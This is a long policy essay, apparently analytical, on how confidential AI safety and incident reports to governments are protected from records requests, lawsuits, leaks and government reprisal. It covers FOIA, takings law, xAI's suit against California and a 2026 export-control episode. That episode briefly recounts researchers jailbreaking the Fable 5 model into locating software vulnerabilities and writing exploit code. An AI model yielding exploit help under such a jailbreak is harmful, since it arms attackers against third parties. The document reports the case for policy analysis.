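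So a rival's records request should not surprise a developer. But FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and a committee that obtains a document can publish it.

### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

A separate federal program offers stronger protection to a narrower class of reports. Congress created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program in 2002 to persuade companies to tell the government about weaknesses in systems such as power grids and telephone networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs it. Qualifying information is exempt from FOIA and from state and local records laws, even after the agency shares it with a state. The program also restricts how the information can be used in lawsuits and regulation.

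To qualify for this protection, a company must submit the information voluntarily, ask for it to be protected and show that it concerns the security of critical infrastructure and is not normally public. A developer would have a strong case if its model had found a way to shut down water-treatment plants, but a weak one if the model had doubled the speed of the developer's research, even though that finding could matter more in the long run. The protection also covers only the submission, so it would not shield the same facts in a report that the developer had to file elsewhere.

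### The secret federal framework

The voluntary framework that the White House finished in August 2026 ought to be the most important protection for models nearing release. The executive order behind it promises participating developers confidentiality and intellectual property protection. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the order left the details, including safeguards for model weights and trade secrets, to be worked out later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework would probably include rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished in September.

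The framework's secrecy has become the subject of a FOIA case. On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text, along with records on the participating companies and the arrangement's legal authority. It sued on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

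Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the letter and index that the government sent on October 30. Officials found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. One was the seven-page framework. Another 28 were messages to AI labs that named "trusted partners", the organizations cleared to use a model before its release. The government said it had derived these names from confidential customer lists submitted to it for national security. For those messages, it cited Exemption 4 and the exemptions for classified information and for material protected by another statute, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

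This is fairly good evidence against the fear that a records request will expose what developers tell the federal government. Officials cited three separate grounds for withholding the developers' information and released nothing. But they were also protecting a criticized arrangement of their own, so they might defend an incident report less vigorously if it embarrassed only the developer. Bot Mutiny also found no court ruling on the officials' reasons.

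The secrecy also makes the framework's protections harder to rely on. Officials presumably show the terms to the developers they invite, but other companies cannot plan around protections they have never seen. Congress and outside lawyers cannot easily judge whether the terms would survive a change of administration.

### State and European records

California's public-records exemption is simpler because it covers incident reports and internal-use summaries as whole documents. The developer doesn't have to prove that any sentence is commercial or secret, and a requester can't ask for the harmless parts.

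From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual account of the reports in anonymized and aggregated form. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law keeps trade secrets out of the government's public reports. Anonymity may be harder to guarantee, because so few developers are above the law's threshold that readers could often guess which one had the incident, although they would learn little about its technology.

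A report's legal protection can change when one government passes it to another. If California forwards an incident report to the federal government, the federal copy falls under FOIA. A state legislature cannot exempt a federal agency's records from a federal statute, so the agency would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another federal exemption to withhold the report. Those exemptions are strong, so the risk is moderate, but the protection still differs from what the developer was promised when it filed. Officials could reduce that difference by sending the report under a written agreement that records the original assurance of privacy.

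In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information that they obtain under the act. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary for their work and must delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's general rules on access to documents let the Commission refuse to release a document if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in release, an exception that Exemption 4 does not have. A developer therefore has slightly more reason to worry that a European report will be released, and that report is also the most detailed one it has to file.

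### When forced disclosure takes property

Developers also have a constitutional argument. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under that rule.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides in order to register them for sale. The agency could use the data when it considered rival companies' applications and could release some of it to the public. The Court held that whether this could be a taking of Monsanto's property depended on when the company had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential. That gave Monsanto a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, so breaking the guarantee could be a taking. Congress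 changed the law in 1978. After that, Monsanto knew that the agency might use or release its data, so it had no such claim for anything it submitted in exchange for a registration.

The Court left the law in place and told Monsanto to seek compensation, so Hattingh overstates the ruling in describing it as having struck down part of the law. Musser stresses the same point, noting that the Court approved a system in which companies went to arbitration over the value of their data before turning to the courts.

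In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court went further and struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand. The state could publish them if doing so might reduce risks to public health. The court found that the companies reasonably expected secrecy, although nobody had expressly promised it, because American law had traditionally let them keep their recipes secret. The Massachusetts law also gave them no way to claim compensation.

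The two judges in the majority disagreed about why this was a taking. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys all its value and is therefore a taking in itself. The other applied the usual test, which weighs the economic damage, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action. According to Musser, this is the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets, and the split makes it hard to say what the decision requires of anyone else.

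Neither case gives a developer much reason to withhold a confidential report from an agency. The developer can still profit from a secret if the agency keeps it. In both cases, the companies objected to the government's wish to publish the information or let competitors benefit from it. Cigarette makers had been giving the federal government a confidential list of ingredients, without brand names, since the 1980s.

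*Monsanto* protects developers that report now. California has promised them confidentiality. If the legislature later published reports the state already held, a developer could cite that promise and demand compensation for any trade secrets in them. The state could change the terms for future reports much more freely.

It is uncertain how freely a government can disclose trade secrets that companies must submit to it. Some scholars think that a government avoids a taking simply by not promising secrecy. Others, Musser explains, object that the government can't make a company give up its property as a condition of a license. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisin growers, reasoning that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a special benefit, unlike permission to sell raisins. A court would have to decide whether a frontier AI model is more like the pesticide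 or the raisins. The developers' own warnings about their models would make it harder for them to argue that the models are like raisins.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI is now testing these arguments against an AI law. AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It lists 12 topics, including the sources of the datasets, their size and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets, and it applies to models released since 2022.

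xAI sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law takes its property in both of the ways the *Philip Morris* judges described, violates the First Amendment, and is too vague. The next day it published a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their summaries without suing.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the ruling in detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any of its own precisely enough. In its complaint, xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not claim that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency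 Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's objection to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

xAI did better on free speech, where the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win, though not the likelihood he needed to suspend the law. He treated AB 2013 as compelling a company to speak directly to the public, as opposed to reporting to the government. In the federal courts that cover California, the first kind of law generally has to pass a stricter test unless it regulates commercial speech, which he thought this one probably did. Confidential reporting to an agency therefore looks safer on this ground too.

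The appeals court heard xAI's case on November 18. It had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the law remains in force. xAI argued in writing that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That may be true, and a fuller record could help the company. Still, the March ruling suggests that a developer will have to say what its secret is, at least to a judge, before a court will excuse it from publishing a general summary.

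Hattingh expects SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer from such challenges than AB 2013, because they exempt trade secrets from publication and because the public has a stronger interest in preventing mass casualties than in learning about training data. That seems right, and it is hard to see how xAI's takings argument would apply to reports that go only to officials.

### What secrecy costs

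A report is useful only to people who can read it and act on it, so promising developers more confidentiality can make their reports less useful. Much of what developers tell California goes to an emergency-management office that has no authority over national security. Arnold and Llerena argue that governors and legislatures should see such reports too, so that new laws address the problems that actually occur. They reason that most of the work is done once a company has written a report, so each additional official who can use it increases the return on that work.

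European officials may soon learn things about American models that American agencies don't know. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement, and they urge the United States to invest in one. Each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, so the case for sharing is strongest for a specific finding that another agency could act on and weakest for bulk access.

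Secrecy also keeps out people who could tell officials that a report is wrong. Arnold and Llerena observe that after the attack on Hugging Face, many of the best questions came from academics, skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its rivals. Outside researchers discovered the faked logs. If OpenAI had told only the state, in confidence, California's emergency office might have had to judge the company's account alone, with far less expertise than the company had.

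A framework that nobody outside can read creates a similar problem. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, accepts that the government may have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but asks it to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the process. This distinction is sensible because rules for how officials will handle a company's secrets don't reveal the secrets, and publishing the rules would let developers see what the government was offering them.

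Officials can get some of the benefits of disclosure without publishing whole reports. They can let outside experts read them under confidentiality agreements, warn companies about a flaw without saying who found it, or publish combined figures, as California will. Arnold and Llerena also propose letting developers submit some reports in anonymized and aggregated form. That might make companies more candid about minor incidents, but it would work poorly for serious ones because officials would not know which developer to contact.

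### Hattingh's two remedies

Hattingh wants the law to limit secrecy claims in the safety documents that developers publish. The first proposal is a public-interest exception, under which a company could not redact as a trade secret any information the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The company could still redact that information on other grounds, such as national security, and the law could name items that always stay secret, such as model weights.

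Some states have similar exceptions. California's Public Resources Code excludes some health and safety data from trade-secret protection, and Pennsylvania's storage-tank rules can require a company to disclose information that affects public health even if it is a trade secret.

The second proposal is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the attorney general with a justification.
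2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to convey the information.
4. The developer publishes the corrected document.

Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let officials challenge trade-secret claims. Hattingh considers the exception the more important of the two because it would set expectations early. If the law always defers to AI companies' claims of secrecy, a court may find, as in *Philip Morris*, that the companies had come to rely on that deference. Hattingh finds this ironic in California's case because the expert report behind the state's law cited the tobacco industry's secrecy as a mistake to avoid.

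The exception would do little without the procedure, because each developer would decide for itself whether the public needed to know. The procedure would also improve disclosure to the government, a benefit Hattingh doesn't dwell on, because officials would see the unredacted text in every case. However, the developer would be sending that text to the attorney general, the official most likely to sue. Hattingh allows for an independent body to review it instead, which seems better for encouraging disclosure to the government.

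Neither remedy should extend to confidential incident reports without care. If officials could publish any report when they thought the public interest required it, a developer would have to write each one as though its rivals might read it. It would be safer to settle in advance which parts can become public, such as the fact and consequences of an incident, and which should stay confidential, such as training methods. A developer that knew this when it filed could put the sensitive material in a separate annex, and under *Monsanto* it would have little ground to complain if the state then published the rest. Musser recommends similar clarity about what a government may release and when, along with arbitration over compensation for any secrets it reveals.

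### How much of the worry survives

The risk that an American public-records request will reveal trade secrets gives developers little reason to delay a report. The earlier example of a six-month lead assumed a 25% chance that a report would reach rivals, which gave reporting an expected cost of $15 million. If a successful records request were the only danger, 1% might be a more reasonable guess. The expected cost would then be $600,000, and each month of waiting would save the developer only $100,000. With a 5% monthly chance of being found out, waiting would lose money on average if exposure cost more than $2 million. These figures are invented, but the legal protections would have to be much weaker than they look to change the conclusion.

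The worry is more justified for detailed European reports, documents that reach Congress, and facts about an accident that may not count as commercial. Developers also have reason to fear that someone will steal or leak a report, or that a government will use what it learns against the company, and exemptions from public-records laws don't address these risks. A lawyer who advises against disclosure "because of trade secrets" may have one of them in mind.

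Officials can find out whether trade secrecy is the real obstacle by offering to protect the secret. They could let the developer mark the sensitive passages, move them to an annex or show them to a few officials on its own premises. A developer that is worried about revealing a training method should be able to accept one of these offers and report everything else on time. If it still won't say that an incident happened, it is probably worried about what the government would do in response.

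## Leaks to rivals and foreign states

An exemption from a public-records law binds the officials who answer requests, but it does not stop a hacker or an official who takes files to a new job. There seems to be no public case yet of a developer's confidential safety report leaking from a government, but California has required such reports for less than a year. Better evidence comes from listed companies, chemical plants and banks, which have had to give governments sensitive information for much longer.

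### Hackers

In 2016 hackers broke into the system through which US listed companies file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, they copied thousands of test filings, which companies can submit to check that the system will accept the real ones. Some contained earnings the companies had not yet announced. On May 19, one company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. The hackers stole it six minutes later, and between 3:42 and 3:59 an accomplice bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. At 4:02 the company announced that it expected record earnings. The accomplice made more than $270,000 within about a day.

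The SEC (2019) put the total profits at $4.1 million or more, from trading ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements. Both accounts describe charges, not court findings. Test filings did not have to contain real figures, so the companies could have protected themselves without telling the SEC any less. Stolen figures can also be valuable even when they are about to become public, as in the May 19 trade, where the company published its results 24 minutes after the theft.

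The second case involves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which the June 2026 executive order made partly responsible for identifying models with advanced cyber abilities. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a device connected to CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Chemical plants had used the tool to file required reports on their dangerous chemicals, weak points and security plans. CISA (2024) warned the companies that the intruder might have seen these filings, but it found no evidence that any had left the system. CISA had encrypted the data, and the intruder could not reach the keys.

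The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 US banks, did much worse. From May 2023 to February 2025, hackers had access to more than 100 of its email accounts and about 150,000 emails, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. The OCC (2025) acknowledged that the hackers had reached highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Banks also routinely send the agency assessments of weaknesses in their own computer networks (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025, *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*). Nobody had publicly identified the hackers by April 2025, but foreign states do attack such agencies. In December 2024 the Treasury revealed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered its network through an outside supplier and reached some unclassified documents.

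After the OCC breach, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the agency information electronically. This is the best evidence here that a leak makes companies share less, but it doesn't quite show that the banks hid anything, because the OCC's examiners still had access to bank information on site. An AI developer's reaction could do more harm. A developer that lost confidence in California's security could not lawfully stop filing, but it could make its filings vaguer, and the state has no examiners inside the company to get the missing details.

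Citigroup did not cut back. Robertson and colleagues note that the OCC was overseeing it more tightly than its peers, which would suggest that pressure keeps companies disclosing. Banking Dive's source said that Citigroup had not been in the habit of emailing classified information, which would suggest instead that companies keep disclosing when they have safe channels.

The agencies were also slow to tell companies about the breaches. CISA wrote to the chemical companies almost five months after the intrusion. Many banks learned of the OCC breach from the press, according to Sagalow (2025), although the agency had issued a public notice in February. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. They would have more reason to trust the state if it promised to tell them about its own breaches as quickly.

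### Officials with ties to a competitor

Hiring an official is less risky for a rival company than hacking an agency. In 2015 a senior employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) was applying for jobs at large banks. These banks had to give the FDIC "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure that describe their weaknesses. The day after one bank contacted her about a job, she printed its plan from a secure database. On her last day at work she copied several banks' plans to portable drives, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Senior Employee at FDIC Convicted of Embezzling Confidential Documents*. A jury convicted her of theft in 2018. She was not charged with passing the plans to anyone, but she could have shown each prospective employer its competitors' weaknesses.

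In another case, Goldman Sachs hired a bank examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2014. A friend still at the Fed gave the former examiner confidential documents about a Goldman client he had once supervised, and he circulated the information among his new colleagues, according to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*. The Federal Reserve also alleged, the article reports, that a Goldman banker had asked him for confidential information while he was still at the Fed and interviewing for the job.

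Agencies that oversee AI developers will probably find such conflicts harder to avoid. Few people can judge whether a new training method is dangerous, and many of those who can have worked for a developer or might want to. An agency that excluded all of them would struggle to understand the reports it received. A milder rule would make officials wait a year before joining a developer. Technical leads often last only months, so most of what an official knew would be out of date by then. But the rule would put off good candidates, who would have to give up a year of much higher pay.

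### Informal sharing and the press

The Commerce Department runs the federal center that tests new AI models. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *AP sources* (2026), carried by PBS News, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In July, Whitford's *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (2026) had described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. Neither article describes a leak, but if officials pass on what they learn through informal channels, a developer can't know who has seen its test results, and a leak would be hard to trace.

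A leak to the press reaches rivals and foreign states at the same time. A draft of the OCC's letter to Congress about its email breach seems to have leaked this way, since Bloomberg's reporters saw it.

Press reports can also reveal that a company has narrowed what it gives a regulator. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a bank whose lawyers told New York's Department of Financial Services in 2018 that a search for documents would cover the bank's global operations. The bank allegedly left out its Baltic subsidiaries without saying so. The department received no substantive documents from those subsidiaries until March 2019, after media reports had alerted it to the omission. The bank and its New York branch agreed to pay $50 million. From January the same department will receive New York's AI incident reports.

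### What a rival could learn from a short report

A leaked report can help a rival even if it contains no code or data. Suppose a rival is considering ten ways to make a model better at long research projects. Each costs $20 million to try, and only one works. If the rival tries them one at a time in random order, it will spend $110 million on average to find the one that works. A leaked report that names the method would cut that to $20 million. A vaguer report that narrows the choice to two would cut it to $30 million on average, saving the rival $80 million, compared with $90 million for the report that names the method.

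Removing technical detail from a report protects a developer less if the remaining text still points rivals to the right area of research. A report that describes only what the model did is much safer because, although it may encourage rivals, it doesn't show them where to look.

The danger is greatest for models that a developer hasn't released. Rivals can test a model once it is on sale, but before then a report may be the only evidence outside the company that the model has a particular ability. A foreign intelligence service might care more about how the developer monitors its AI agents or protects its model weights, because these details could help it plan a theft. Most incident reports could leave such details out. The summaries of internal-use risk are harder to write safely, because an honest one might have to reveal gaps in the monitoring.

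### Developers leak too

Developers' own secrets are not safe either. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an employee forum, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also thought the theft posed no danger to the country, since as far as they knew the hacker was acting privately and had no links to another state.

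They may have been right about the hacker, but the FBI was better placed to check, and it could not do so unless it knew about the theft. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, warned its board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI later fired him. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that his dismissal was political. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

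The public learned of the breach at OpenAI 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people talked to reporters. SB 53 would probably not require OpenAI to report the same theft today, because the hacker took no model weights and hurt nobody.

More recent cases involve insiders. In March 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese company (Fortune, 2024). In October 2026 an OpenAI engineer was under arrest, accused of hiding a listening device in a conference room to record conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, 2026) that AI companies need tighter controls on what their employees can access.

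These cases weaken the argument for not telling officials. In the earlier example of 100 employees who each have a 1% chance of revealing a finding, telling five equally careful officials would raise the chance of a leak only from about 63% to about 65%. However, an agency gathers reports from every developer in one place, so a single break-in could expose them all. From January three states will collect reports, often about the same incidents, and each extra copy gives hackers another target.

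### What safer handling costs

Agencies can get a good deal of protection with little sacrifice by not using email. CISA's investigators found no sign that data had left its encrypted system, while hackers had access to the OCC's mailboxes for 21 months. The two attacks differed in other ways, but encryption clearly helped. Sagalow notes that encrypted sharing platforms are safer than email and less tedious than paper or flash drives. Officials who read the reports lose almost nothing when these platforms are used, and omissions are no harder to notice. The other measures involve bigger trade-offs.

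Developers could put less in writing. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people whom chemical plants had submitted for terrorist screening. This limited what a thief could take, but it also left CISA unable to warn those people directly. CISA had to ask the companies to notify them, and Senator Charles Grassley puts their number at 506,191. Similarly, officials who don't know which software an AI agent broke through can't warn its other users. Sparse reports also make narrowing easier to hide, because officials can't tell whether a developer left out a detail for security or to avoid embarrassment. A list of the omitted topics would at least let officials ask about them.

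An oral briefing leaves no report to steal, and officials can ask questions on the spot. If they visit the developer, they can read documents there without taking copies. But they then have to rely on memory and notes, and a specialist who missed the meeting can't study the evidence later. Officials may also be unable to prove what the developer left out. New York's regulator had a written request and the bank's internal messages to compare with what it received, so it could show that the bank had narrowed its search.

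One remedy is for the developer to keep a written record of what it told officials, while the agency keeps only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the text. The hash reveals almost nothing about a long document. Investigators could later demand the record and check it against the hash, which would no longer match if anyone had changed a word.

Classified channels protect better against foreign states, but far fewer people can use them. Many state officials lack security clearances, and so do many of the developers' researchers, some of whom are foreign citizens. Those researchers are the most likely to notice that a report plays down their findings. If the company's lawyers and a few cleared managers handle the whole exchange, the developer can narrow or shade its account with less risk that anyone will object.

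Limiting a report to named recipients has a similar drawback, even if the report isn't classified. The official who would recognize a finding's importance may not be on the list, and the people on it may have nobody to ask. Recipients should be able to add a specialist quickly and record why.

Access logs are less of a burden. The FDIC's monitoring software showed which files its departing employee had copied, but only after she had copied them. The FDIC also stopped most employees from using portable storage after other departing employees took data, according to Nextgov's *Former Employee Mistakenly Takes FDIC Data with Him on the Way Out* (2016). Developers might want to see the logs to check that officials are being careful. Sharing them during an investigation would be a mistake, because they would show the company which passages interested the investigators.

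Individuals who leak bank information have often received light penalties. One former FDIC employee got two years' probation and a $3,600 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FDIC Employee Fined for Leaking Financial Data* (2010). The former examiner at Goldman also got two years' probation, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*, though the Federal Reserve (2015) barred him from banking for life. Goldman paid $50 million to New York and accepted a three-year break from some advisory work, and the Federal Reserve later fined it $36 million. Large fines for the company that receives a leak seem more useful, because they give rivals a reason to refuse the information and to watch what new employees bring.

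Harsher penalties for officials could backfire if they applied to every unauthorized conversation. An official who suspected that a developer had left something out might be afraid to ask another agency or the researcher who ran the test. The law could avoid this by punishing officials who pass reports to competitors, foreign states or anyone who pays for them, while protecting those who take their doubts to an inspector general or a cleared expert.

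## Fear of restrictions, lawsuits and nationalization

A report can hurt the developer that files it even if nobody leaks it, because the government may act on it. Officials who learn that a model is unusually powerful or unsafe might block its release, control who can use it, sue its maker or try to take over part of the company. A developer that expects this has a reason to delay reporting until the model is on sale or the flaw is fixed, and then to describe the problem mildly.

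This reasoning assumes that the government would otherwise learn nothing, or learn too late to act. That assumption failed for Anthropic in June 2026, when officials heard about a flaw in its newest model from another company. About a day later, Anthropic had to take its two most capable models offline.

### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this kind of fear in planned economies. Soviet planners based each year's target partly on the previous year's output, so a factory manager who beat the target easily could expect a harder one. Managers held back output to avoid this.

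Martin Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how much the practice weakens an incentive. Suppose a factory earns $1 for every unit above its target, and planners raise the next target by half of any excess. One extra unit earns $1 now, but the higher targets that follow take some of it back every year. If the arrangement lasts indefinitely and the interest rate is 10%, the extra unit is worth:

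$1 × 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) = about $0.17

The manager therefore behaves as though the bonus were a sixth of its stated size.

Weitzman took the planners' rule as given. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, explained why a sensible planner would end up with such a rule. In their model, the planner doesn't know how efficient a firm is, but it can revise its terms after seeing the firm's first results. Once a firm shows that it is efficient, the planner does best by demanding more. The firm foresees this, so it may imitate an inefficient firm unless the planner pays it enough at the start to reveal its efficiency. The planner would gain if it could credibly promise not to exploit what it learns, but it can't.

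An AI developer faces a similar ratchet effect if each ability it reveals leads officials to require more tests, stronger safeguards or a longer wait before release. But while a factory can hide its capacity for years by producing less, a developer has to show customers what its model can do in order to sell it. The ratchet effect should therefore matter most before release and for models that stay in internal use. Also, unlike a planner who raises a factory's targets, a government often ought to demand more when it learns that a model is dangerous. It could reasonably promise developers that its response will be predictable and no harsher than the finding justifies, but it would be a mistake to promise that nothing will follow from their reports.

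### The June 2026 directive

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. The aim was for the companies to repair their own systems before hackers had anything similar. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, which shared an underlying model with the new Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards against misuse. The US government had helped test those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

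Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and that officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

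Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 1 p.m., according to Axios's source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down because of a national-security threat it did not describe. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access.

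Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason, and officials later offered several. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the decision, who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

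In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Sagalow reports that when members asked Kessler whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

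On the technical question, the public evidence favors Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic shared Amazon's report with, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the finding. The government has not published any tests that contradict Anthropic's results.

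Restoring the models took almost three weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where, according to a US official, the federal testing center and the National Security Agency rejected its first changes as inadequate (Axios, *How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government restored access to Mythos for some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

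### Whether Anthropic's own disclosures played a part

Early press accounts pointed to a public trigger. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the directive to a jailbreak that a well-known figure had posted on X on June 10. Anthropic's later account and most other reporting point instead to a private report by Amazon. In both versions, the government got the finding from someone other than Anthropic. Anthropic briefly had the chance to report Amazon's discovery first, but nothing public suggests that it did. It may not have considered doing so, since it thought the discovery was trivial.

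A separate disclosure had already damaged Anthropic's standing. Weeks earlier, the company had given officials a list of 111 organizations that were to get access to Mythos, and they approved it. Anthropic later told them that about 50 more organizations had access. It did not name the additions for several days, according to White House officials who spoke to the Washington Post (Kim, 2026, *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*). One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of links to China.

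*Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the administration considered export controls at that point but held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access. The Post's sources were anonymous, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. But a source close to Anthropic also told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, and that Anthropic did so quickly.

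If the officials' account is right, Anthropic was at fault for a short delay. Officials had approved all 111 organizations on the original list, and they lost trust in Anthropic over the ones they heard about afterwards. A nervous lawyer could still conclude that the company should never have handed over any names, since one of them nearly brought on export controls.

Anthropic's public warnings about Mythos probably mattered too. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that some observers blamed Anthropic's own marketing, arguing that a company that repeatedly calls its technology dangerous should expect the government to believe it. A developer that described the same model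 more modestly might have attracted less attention.

Anthropic seems to have suffered more from surprising officials than from being candid with them. Officials imposed no restriction after Anthropic gave them advance notice of Fable's release, but they imposed a severe one within a day of hearing about a flaw from Amazon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw instead of dismissing it. That claim may be self-serving, but it suggests that reporting the flaw early, along with a fix, would have helped.

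Still, the notice and the joint testing did little to protect Anthropic. Other developers could see that a company can cooperate for weeks and then lose its main product in an afternoon. OpenAI had no known part in the episode, yet at the start of July its GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company and the government held daily technical discussions about releasing it.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

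Some developers may fear that officials who already dislike a company will use the information it shares to punish it. Anthropic's conflict with the Defense Department gives them some reason for this fear.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company would not allow the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei three days to accept such language, and Amodei refused on February 26, according to the court record cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

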